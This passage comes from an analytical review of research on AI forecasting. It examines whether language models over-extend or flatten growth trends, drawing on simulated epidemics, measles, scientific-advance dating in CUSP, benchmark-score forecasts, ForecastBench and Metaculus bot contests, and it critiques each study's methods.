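Models from different companies differ in much more than capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These were a base model and a post-trained assistant at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models received no instructions. They continued the list of numbers, as in Gruver and colleagues' method, ten times for each of 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight lines without a drop.

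The table shows CRPS 210 steps ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the best and worst tenth of the series.

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. For the smaller model, post-training barely changed the loss on the typical epidemic, but it made the loss more than ten times as large on 41% of the epidemics. For the larger model, it did so on 63% of the epidemics and also made the typical forecast worse. The four versions did about equally well on straight lines. They also did not differ clearly on the epidemics sixteen steps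 ahead, so the harm grows as the continuation gets longer.

A loss of 10¹⁶ infections has no physical meaning, but a model can produce one by continuing to multiply, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the number of people is limited.

The comparison supports the claim that capable models extend growth too far, since it varies size and post-training within one family. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combines several kinds of training and didn't release the intermediate versions. Assistant models are trained on a different format from a bare list of numbers, which may explain some of their errors. Llama 3.1 is also an old model family by now.

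### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflations

The same pattern appeared in real data. On COVID-19 counts from 60 countries, more capable models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.49). House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and 12 hyperinflations showed the same tendency, but Merrill and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because there are so few series. They found no relationship between capability and accuracy for influenza.

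Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because those series contain breaks. They acknowledge that the results therefore can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. This is like looking only at the columns for an outcome of 60 in the example above.

The 1,339 measles seasons were supposed to avoid this problem, although only seasons that peaked above 50 cases were included. The models saw 12 weeks of counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. This is weaker evidence than the simulated epidemics provide. When Merrill and colleagues removed the three Mistral models, which were among the most accurate, the correlation at 16 weeks fell to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

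In forecasts made sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of measles counts fell below the models' 90th percentiles, where 90% should have, and only 10% fell below their medians, where half should have. More capable models gave higher 90th percentiles, which the counts exceeded less often.

Capable models probably scored worse because, although most forecasts were moderately too low, a few were absurdly high. The best models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, but at least three others, including OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged more than 100,000. Only explosive forecasts on some of the series could produce an average like that. Merrill and colleagues instead attribute the worse scores to outcomes usually staying near the median and only occasionally reaching the upper tail, but in their measles figures, outcomes were usually above the 90% value.

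The low forecasts may not show that models, like people, flatten growth too early, because the measles data also have a selection problem, which works in the opposite direction from the others. *ForecastBench-Sim*, a November 2026 paper from the same team, points out that the researchers looked at the complete season to choose a starting point before its peak. Every outbreak was therefore bound to grow further after the last value shown. A forecaster in the middle of a real season doesn't know this and should allow for the chance that the peak has already passed.

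In the November paper, measles outcomes exceeded the models' 75% values 60% of the time at two weeks, 81% at eight weeks and 82% at 20 weeks. If those values were right, outcomes would exceed them at most 25% of the time, but all 28 models were above 25% at the longest horizon. The forecasts started before the peak, which probably explains much of the error at short range, when many outbreaks were still growing. It's less clear that this explains the error at 20 weeks, when many outbreaks should have been past their peak. The forecasts were usually too low, which is the reverse of the error people associate with this line of research. That is reason enough to report how often forecasts were too high alongside the average loss.

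### Warnings and labels

Merrill and colleagues warned models that the trend might not continue, but this made little difference. The warning should have helped if models extend growth too far because they are given only numbers. On the hyperinflation series, an explicit cue about a possible break even made the forecasts less well calibrated, meaning that outcomes matched the stated probabilities less closely.

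Telling the models what the series measured had mixed results. When the prompt identified the series as COVID-19 cases, more capable models no longer did worse. For house prices, simulated epidemics and measles, the label weakened the reversal without removing it. In a test with eight measles seasons and a label, for instance, the correlation at 16 weeks was −0.25. The label didn't help for hyperinflation.

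The improvement on COVID-19 may come partly from memory, since the pandemic is in the training data of nearly all these models and a label may help them recall how the real waves went. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models can recall the hyperinflations too. Merrill and colleagues asked four of the models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 countries and periods, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, got all 12 right. Both wrong answers were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, and they accurately described the boom but not the currency collapse that began in late 1997.

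Such knowledge can have little effect on a forecast. For Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", which was the right alternative, but gave it almost no weight. It followed the trend instead, and its medians were about seven million times higher than the actual values.

More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. Merrill and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum in most of the tests on series, so they repeated the labelled measles test with extended reasoning for three capable models, including Opus 4.6. The forecasts improved somewhat at 8 to 12 weeks for at least one of them, but the correlations at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 0.03. In the game, the reversal was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default (−0.56 at 210 turns, compared with −0.42 for the whole panel), although with only 11 models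 the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is separate evidence that a model's stated forecast may not use everything the model has computed internally. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. On a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, the probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's stated ones, and two larger models gave the same result. When the researchers removed an influential source from the prompt, the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. They didn't study fast-growing series, so it is only a guess that Opus 4.6 had a better internal estimate for Brazil. But their results suggest that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it extended a trend.

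A label can also make models underestimate later values more often. The November *ForecastBench-Sim* compared forecasts of the same measles series with and without a label identifying them as measles. Twenty weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75% value 85.5% of the time without the label and 91.8% of the time with it. This comparison covers only a small part of the data, at most 247 series per model. Still, a label that prevents a few explosive forecasts could plausibly make ordinary ones too low while improving the average score.

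### A follow-up with a different result

The reversal did not reappear in the November paper, which tested 24 models, including some much newer than those in the May study. On numerical questions about Freeciv, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59. It was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns, where the May study had found a correlation of −0.36.

Newer models may be better at this, but the questions also changed. The new questions cover cities, territory, technologies and conquests, and leave out treasuries, which had produced the strongest reversal. The team also changed the scoring by replaying each game 1,000 times from turn 60 and comparing the forecasts with the whole range of results, rather than with one outcome per game. With all these changes, it's impossible to tell which mattered most.

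In the paper's new simulated epidemics, the correlation was +0.75 without a vaccine and +0.67 when the prompt announced a vaccination campaign. The models had much more information than with the unlabelled series, because the report they received gave the disease parameters and the region's population of 5,000. They also had to forecast only the next 20 or 40 days. The population size sets a ceiling on the forecast, which can help a model avoid the explosive values that ruined the scores on the unlabelled series. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a simple calculation that applied the standard epidemic equations to the numbers in the report.

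In the new Freeciv games, the models' most common error was forecasting too little growth. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 59% of the time at 30 turns and 56% at 150 turns, with a high of 69% in between. On yes-or-no questions whose true probability was between 5% and 95%, all 24 models gave probabilities that were too low on average. They underestimated by more than 20 percentage points the chance that a quantity would pass a threshold or that an event would happen. The number of wonders (special buildings) was one of the exceptions, with outcomes exceeding the 75th-percentile forecast only 8% of the time.

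These low forecasts could come from missing knowledge rather than a habit of flattening trends. Most quantities in Freeciv grow strongly after turn 60, and conquests and wonders have barely begun by then, so the report contains little evidence of the growth to come. A simple rule that added the average change from other games to the current value beat every model by a wide margin, but it used information about later turns that the models didn't have. A player who had never seen the second half of a game might make the same mistake. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show models the later history of several similar games and check whether their forecasts were still too low.

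## Dates for scientific advances and forecasts of AI progress

To predict the date of a scientific advance, a model has to estimate from its training text how hard the problem is and how fast the field is moving, whereas a list of numbers shows the trend directly. The predicted dates tend to be too late, and the largest test of this looks at first like strong evidence that models predict slowdowns too early.

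*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The AI results come from lists of popular papers and benchmark leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the results into questions, and Grok-3, a model from another company, filtered out faulty ones. That left 17,429 questions of four types: whether someone will achieve the result by a given month, which of four technical approaches will work, how one might solve the problem, and in what month and year the result will appear.

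For example, a paper from December 2025 reported compounds that strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose knowledge cutoff is August 2025, predicted that this probably wouldn't be achieved by December 2025 and picked the wrong approach. It predicted the result for November 2029, almost four years late.

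The table shows the errors for all six models. A positive date error means the forecast was too late, and the date-error columns cover only results from after each model's knowledge cutoff. The last two columns show the rate of yes answers for the real results and for altered versions with a higher number or an extra condition.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Mean date error (months) | Median date error (months) | "Yes" to real results | "Yes" to altered results |
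|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | +9.5 | +6.5 | 64% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | +12.6 | +13.0 | 27% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | +15.7 | +10.0 | 47% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | +25.6 | +12.0 | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | +4.9 | +4.0 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +35.9 | +26.0 | 19% | 23% |

All six models gave dates that were too late on average, but not on every question. GPT-5.4, for example, must have given some dates that were too early. It missed by more than two years in 46% of its answers, and if all of those had been too late, they alone would have added more than 11 months to its average error, which was only 9.5 months.

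Llama 3.3's small error is probably luck. Many of its answers fall around the middle of 2025 whatever the question, and the average publication date of the results in CUSP is February 2025.

### Only the advances that arrived

Wu and colleagues interpret the late dates as a systematic bias, which they call temporal conservatism. But CUSP contains only results that had appeared by March 2026, so it has the selection problem described earlier, which can have a large effect.

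Suppose there are 96 open problems at the start of 2024, and researchers will solve one each month until the end of 2031. A forecaster knows this but not the order, so they predict the midpoint, the start of 2028, for every problem. Their average error over all 96 is zero. But someone who collects the solved problems at the end of March 2026 will have only the first 27, with an average solution date of mid-February 2025. On those, the unbiased forecaster's predictions look 34.5 months too late on average, almost as late as GPT-4o's.

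In general, if solutions arrive evenly over N months and the sample contains only those from the first c months, this forecaster will appear late by

$$\frac{N - c}{2}$$

months. Being able to tell easy problems from hard ones reduces the figure. If the forecaster knows which 48 problems researchers will solve in the first four years, they can date those to the start of 2026 and the rest to the start of 2030. The sample then contains only problems from the first group, so N is 48 and the apparent lateness is 10.5 months. The average error in such a sample therefore depends on skill as well as bias.

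The formula also gives the span N that would make an unbiased forecaster look as late as each model. For GPT-5.4, which Wu and colleagues scored on only the seven months after its cutoff, N is a little over two years. It is about three years for Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a little over four for DeepSeek R1, six for GPT-OSS and eight for GPT-4o. These figures are rough because real advances don't arrive evenly, but none seems unreasonable for problems hard enough that their solutions appear in *Nature*. Leading journals also favor surprising results, so the sample probably overrepresents advances that came sooner than most experts expected.

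The models are hard to compare because their cutoffs differ. GPT-5.4's dates are less late than GPT-4o's, but it was forecasting over a much shorter period. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 can be compared more directly, because every result in CUSP came after both of their cutoffs. The selection of results therefore doesn't explain the 31-month difference between them. GPT-4o gives later dates than Llama 3.3, but telling which is more accurate would require a sample that also included advances that haven't happened yet.

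### A question about the future with an answer in the past

The wording of the date questions is probably part of why the models' dates are too late. A typical question asks when the model predicts that "a method will be developed", although the method already existed when the models were tested. Another asks by which date "in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, although a system reached that score in June 2025. A model that assumes it is 2026 can't give the right date without contradicting the question.

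There is some evidence for this in the scores. For each date, Wu and colleagues calculate

$$e^{-0.1 d}$$

where d is the number of months between the forecast and the truth. An exact answer scores 1 and a miss of a year scores about 0.30. One would expect models to do better on results from before their cutoff, since they may have read about them. All four models with results on both sides of their cutoff did worse. DeepSeek R1 averaged about 0.15 on results from before its cutoff and 0.33 on later ones. The likeliest explanation is that the models gave future dates for everything, and those dates happened to be closer to the more recent results.

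Wu and colleagues also note that a forecaster who always named the average date of the results after the cutoff would score far better than any model, for example 0.86 against GPT-5.4's 0.27. But this forecaster knows something the models didn't, that every result falls within a few months of that date, so the comparison mostly shows how valuable that information is.

For a fair test, a researcher would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, perhaps from research roadmaps or registered clinical trials, and keep the problems that nobody solves on the list. The model would estimate the probability that each problem is solved by certain dates, and the researcher could score those estimates as each date passes, without waiting for every problem to be solved. If the model gives each of 100 problems a 20% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, it was too pessimistic if 35 are solved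 by then and too optimistic if 10 are.

Another, easier fix is to keep CUSP's results and tell the model that each one appeared between the model's cutoff and March 2026. In the formula, N would equal c, and an unbiased forecaster would have an average error of zero. This would test whether models date advances too late within a known period, but not whether they expect progress in general to be too slow.

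### Whether an advance will happen

The models were not consistently pessimistic on the yes-or-no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS and GPT-4o mostly said no, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 mostly said yes, and DeepSeek R1 split about evenly. None of them could tell the real results from the altered ones. With real and altered results weighted equally, accuracy on results after the cutoff ranged from 45% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the six models said yes slightly more often to the altered results than to the real ones.

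These questions are extremely hard, however. One asks whether a film one micrometre thick will block about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference by October 2025, and the altered version changes the figure to 75. Few people could say which figure is real without having read the paper. The "no" answers are also less certain than they look, because the validation only checked that the paper's abstract didn't support the altered claim, not whether another group had achieved it.

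Saying no to most of the real results isn't clear evidence of pessimism either. A very specific finding is unlikely to appear by a particular month, and GPT-5.4 gave roughly this reason when it doubted the opioid result. Its answer was wrong because the question described a real finding.

These answers contradict the dates. Llama 3.3 said yes to 93% of the real results, each with a deadline in the month when the result appeared, but more than half of the dates it gave for the same results were after that deadline. So for at least two-fifths of the results, it said both that the advance would happen by the deadline and that it would happen later. DeepSeek R1 also contradicted itself about GLM-4.5, a Chinese model. It gave a 70% chance that a model of limited size would reach three demanding benchmark scores by August 2025, which did happen, but it dated the same achievement to July 2026.

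A person with a firm view about the pace of progress would not answer this way. At least some of the lateness must come from how models respond when asked for a date. Someone who asked only the yes-or-no questions would have concluded that Llama 3.3 was far too optimistic.

Wu and colleagues also gave people questions on 100 of the AI results, with the same background material that GPT-4o received. People were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. People also scored higher on dates, with 0.65 against 0.54. But the results were already public, and participants only had instructions to skip any they recognized, so some of their advantage could come from results they partly remembered. GPT-4o was also among the weakest of the six models on dates, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against a current model.

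### Fields of science and earlier sources

The models dated AI results much more accurately than results in other fields. Their average score was 0.46 for AI, compared with 0.19 for chemistry, 0.21 for materials science, 0.22 for physics and between 0.25 and 0.29 for biology, medicine, neuroscience and environmental science. A forecaster who was always off by eight months would score about 0.46, and one who was always off by 17 months would score 0.19.

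This doesn't mean that models understand AI better, since they were no better than chance at predicting whether an AI result would happen, and they picked the right technical approach less often than in biology or medicine. They may simply expect AI to move quickly and so give earlier dates, which are closer to the truth in a sample that ends in March 2026. Llama 3.3's scores hardly vary between fields, as one would expect from a model that keeps answering mid-2025. Wu and colleagues don't break down the signed errors by field, so it is unclear whether the dates for AI were less late or just less scattered.

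Search helped a little when Wu and colleagues let four models look up web material from before the knowledge cutoff for 500 of the results. GPT-4o's average error fell from 34 months to 21. Nearly all of its errors were dates that were too late, so search probably moved its dates about a year earlier. Much of the material it found was probably already in its training data, which suggests that GPT-4o had not made full use of that information without search.

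The other models gained much less on results from after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.24 to 0.31, DeepSeek R1's from 0.35 to 0.43, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 0.27 to 0.28. With unrestricted search, which lets a model look up the paper and read off the date, GPT-5.4 reached 0.75. No forecaster could therefore close the remaining difference, which Wu and colleagues call a forecasting gap.

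### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date avoid the selection problem, because they can be checked against an actual score whether progress is fast or slow. CUSP includes some of these forecasts in what Wu and colleagues call a time capsule. In April 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was 56.8% without tools such as web search. The table shows the six models' forecasts of the best score without tools on three later dates.

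| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 65% | 68% |

DeepSeek R1 forecasts that the record will be broken between April and October 2027, which is impossible. Each forecast is evidently quite noisy, so small differences between them mean little.

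All six models forecast a sharp slowdown. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best score was 8.3% when the benchmark launched in early 2025 and 48.4% in February 2026. From launch to April 2026, the record rose by about 3.2 percentage points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 76% by October, but the models' forecasts ranged from 59% to 68%.

Progress slowed even more than that. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% as the best score in late October 2026. Five of the six forecasts were 0.6 to 6.6 points too high, and DeepSeek R1's was too low. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and doesn't state whether the models had tools, so its figure may not be exactly comparable with the April record. But the figure is below the April record with tools (64.7%), which suggests that it should be compared with the forecasts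 without tools.

So the flattening that the models predicted wasn't premature. It wasn't obvious that scores would slow so soon, since human experts get around 90% in their own fields. The benchmark's creators had also been slightly too optimistic. At launch they thought a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible, but the record was still below that in February.

For another question in the time capsule, the models predicted when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would reach 83%. The record was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted a later month. This is weak evidence of a bias. The score passed 83% within about a month, so hardly any forecast could have been too early. Wu and colleagues could also report this question only because the score had already reached 83%.

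The models' forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are even less informative. The record was 94.6%, which left only 5.4 points to gain, and the models expected it to reach between 95.2% and 96.5% by October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its main index in September because it was saturated, and has since dropped Humanity's Last Exam too. *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists that exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. By October 2027, there may be no good score for judging GPT-5.4's forecast of 74% on the original exam.

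So far, six forecasts of a score and six of a date can be checked, all from models that newer ones have surpassed. The forecast scores were mostly slightly too high, and the forecast dates were all too late. Nobody seems to have published a collection of language models' forecasts of METR's time horizon or of the computing power used in AI. Both would be better tests of the bias because they have no ceiling at 100%.

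### Estimates of artificial general intelligence

An older study, *AI Predicts AGI* (2024), covered AI progress as a whole. In mid-2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 leading models for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would exist by the end of 2030. The median estimate was 12.5%. Reka-Core gave the lowest, at 3%, and GPT-4o the highest, at 47.6%.

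The median model's estimate for 2030 was a little lower than AI researchers' forecasts imply. In a large survey, researchers put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those two points gives about 16% by 2030. Davide and colleagues consider the models' estimate close to the view of human experts, but they compare it with the survey's figure for 2027. The definitions also differed, and such a small gap may mean nothing.

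Agreement with experts isn't a sign of accuracy, because the experts' forecasts could have been in the models' training data. The question won't resolve until the end of 2030, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 12.5% was too low. The study's most interesting result is that GPT-4o, which gave the latest dates of the six models in CUSP, was the most optimistic of the 16 models about AGI. A general tendency to predict slow technological progress therefore doesn't seem to explain why it dated papers almost three years late.

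### Test scores and experiments

Two other studies asked models to predict results in AI research where no trend is visible. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues gave models written descriptions of 2,290 test results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked for the scores. GPT-5 was off by about 15 percentage points on average, while always guessing the average score would have been off by more than 21. It did about as well on 79 results that had just appeared, so it wasn't simply recalling the scores.

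Park, Mendes and colleagues don't report whether the predictions were too high or too low overall, but they sorted the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy by cause. In 34 cases, GPT-5 stayed too close to the score expected from random guessing, which usually makes a forecast too low. In 32 it underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps, and in 22 it assumed that a model's general ability would carry over to the task. Those two mistakes make forecasts too high, so the largest errors, at least, didn't come mainly from underrating AI.

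The other study is more recent and reports a clear direction, though probably the wrong one. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 288 ideas for changing a small machine-learning program. Half the ideas were meant to improve the program and half to make it worse. One idea was to average the program's predictions with those of a second model, which cut its error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. The models were given each idea with its code and predicted the new score. The researchers then ran the code, which left 269 usable cases.

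The models were fairly good at predicting whether a change would help or hurt. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time and the weakest model, Kimi K3, 69%. To judge the size of the predictions, Bansal and colleagues plotted predicted changes against actual ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean the predictions were as large as the actual changes. The slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the other four models, so the researchers concluded that all five underestimate how much an idea will change the score.

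But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1. Suppose each change is the sum of two independent, equally variable parts, and the forecaster can see only one. The best prediction is the part they can see. It will be smaller than most of the large changes, because the hidden part of a large change usually has the same sign. Plotted against the actual changes, these predictions have a slope of 0.5, and they explain half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.5). For any calibrated forecaster, the slope equals R².

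Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its slope of 0.61 was too steep, not too flat. To see whether predictions are too timid, one should fit the line the other way round, with actual changes plotted against predicted ones. A calibrated forecaster then has a slope of 1, and a timid one has a slope above 1. The new slope is R² divided by the old slope:

| Model | Slope of predictions on outcomes | R² | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
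|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

On average, the actual changes were about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted. The other four models overestimated the changes by more. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the variation in outcomes is random, but this doesn't systematically change the slopes in the last column. Their data are consistent with earlier research they cite, in which language models overestimated the effects of social science experiments.

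## What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid the selection problem, because the organizers score each question however it turns out. The best AI systems now do about as well in them as the best people. But the organizers rank forecasters by average accuracy, so a system could predict that every steep trend will soon flatten and still rank near the top if few questions depended on such trends.

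### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. One of these was whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher on 28 September 2026 than a year earlier. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists eight horizons for the data questions, from a week to ten years. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

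Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. On data questions, it estimates difficulty from all forecasters' scores. The two question types count equally in the overall score.

The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. In October 2025 they still led the best model, GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.081 to its 0.101. Their lead was 0.017 in January 2026, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable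 from the superforecasters by July 2026. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), gives slightly newer figures, from 11 August. The figures use an index on which a constant forecast of 50% earns about 50 points and higher scores are better. On market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

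Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Institute also acknowledges that comparisons with a 2024 benchmark become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for fall 2026.

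A more basic problem with using the market questions to study trends is that forecasters on the main leaderboard, including people, receive the market price with each question. Dominus calculates that submitting that price unchanged would earn 70.9 points. ForecastBench's own test runs typically earned 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. If traders expect a trend to continue, a model that copies their price will appear to expect the same. In half of the market questions, the price was also within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for any bias to matter.

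### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests for AI systems, which it calls bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following weeks and months. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team forecast, did the same for the professionals, and compared the two teams with a head-to-head score:

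$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

Each p is the probability that a team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 70% and the bots gave it about 57%, the bots' score is −20, which was roughly their average in the second quarter of 2025. Their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of −0.26 is equivalent to giving 69.8% where the professionals gave 70%, and with so few questions the difference could easily be chance (p-value = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

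Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) notes that no AI had won before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such finishes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though he works with a company whose bot finished third in the spring Cup.

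### Where a flattened trend would show up

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has risen by 10 a month. If the trend continues, the best forecast for three months ahead is 130. Assume outcomes are normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who damps the trend with φ = 0.8 expects about 119.5, with the same spread. The table shows the correct probabilities for four yes-or-no questions, the damping forecaster's probabilities, and the resulting excess Brier score.

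| Will the index be above … in three months? | Correct probability | Damped forecast | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 0.001 |
| 110 | 98% | 83% | 0.022 |
| 125 | 69% | 29% | 0.160 |
| 150 | 2% | 0.1% | less than 0.001 |

The damping forecaster gives too little probability to every crossing, but the error matters only when the threshold lies near the values the two forecasts predict. For an index that falls by 10 a month, the damping forecaster errs in the opposite direction, giving a 71% chance that the index will still be above 75 after three months when the actual chance is 31%. Pooling rising and falling series would therefore cancel the errors out.

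Most of ForecastBench's data questions ask whether a value will be higher than it is now, as in the first row of the table, though some use a multiple of an earlier value. The current value is the least revealing threshold, because a forecaster can correctly answer "higher" while expecting far too little growth. These questions would identify forecasters who expected the trend to reverse, but not those who expected it to slow down.

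Short horizons also make the error harder to detect. Damping lowers the forecast for the index from 110 to 108 one month ahead, and from 220 to 137 one year ahead. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons longer than a year, but the shortest of these is three years, and the benchmark began in 2024, so nobody can score those forecasts before 2027. In July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for data questions. A system can enter that leaderboard about ten days after submitting its forecasts, when only the one-week questions have come due.

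Averaging across questions makes any remaining error harder to see. If a model makes the 40-point error in the third row on one question in fifty and is perfect on the rest, its average Brier score rises by only 0.003, less than a fifth of the superforecasters' lead in January.

Yes-or-no questions also don't reveal explosive forecasts like those for the simulated epidemics. Nearly a third of Metaculus's spring questions asked for a number, and the bots beat the professionals on those by an average of 3.47 points while losing on the other formats. But the sample was small, and each numeric question has a range. Metaculus rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability inside that range, so a model that extended fast growth absurdly far might get an error message instead of a terrible score.

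ForecastBench separates its data questions from its market questions, and the results provide a little evidence that models don't flatten short-term trends much more than superforecasters do. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May 2026, about two months before the Institute announced parity on market questions. If models had a much stronger flattening bias, they would probably have lagged on the data questions instead. But the Institute points out that looking up a lot of data helps on these questions, which could outweigh a moderate bias. And if both groups flatten trends equally, comparing them can't reveal the bias.

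Existing data allow a better test, because the Institute publishes the questions and many of the forecasts. A researcher could measure the recent slope of each series and sort the questions into rising and falling groups. If the models flatten trends, series in both groups will continue in the same direction more often than the models predict. Sorting by forecast horizon as well would show whether the bias grows with the horizon, as damping implies. Questions that use the current value as the threshold would still be weak evidence, so the researcher should focus on those with a higher or lower threshold.

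Such a test would also have to account for models' optimism or pessimism. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models gave good outcomes too much probability, while two Anthropic models gave them too little. Optimism would raise forecasts of rising incomes, which could hide flattening, and lower forecasts of rising debts, which could exaggerate it.

### Unemployment, the Super Bowl and a leaderboard

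Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* describes three questions on which bots did far better than professionals. One was whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18% in August 2024. The rate had jumped in July. The professionals gave only a 6% chance because they expected the usual seasonal fall, while the bots expected the rise to last and gave 62%. The fall didn't come, and the rate was above 18%.

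Another question asked whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl in 2025. The professionals put the probability at 78%, since he had gone in the two previous years and was often at Donald Trump's side. The bots' forecast was 20%, and he didn't attend. Metaculus attributes the bots' success to the weight they gave the status quo, but the status quo is ambiguous here. One bot's rationale was that there was no public report of plans to attend, and that he would stay away if nothing changed. Since he had gone two years in a row, one could equally say that the status quo was for him to go again.

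Bots that favour the status quo may do so because of their instructions. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is decent advice for the contest, because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved No. Always forecasting 33% on those questions would give a Brier score of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The same advice could make forecasts worse for a quantity that has doubled every few months.

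The third question was whether a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 in a contest in early 2025, when two leading bots were in 277th and 299th place. The professionals gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. A bot did reach the top 100, but the forecasting bots had failed to find the current ranks and were relying on a general assumption that AI was improving. They might have been wrong if they had researched the question better.

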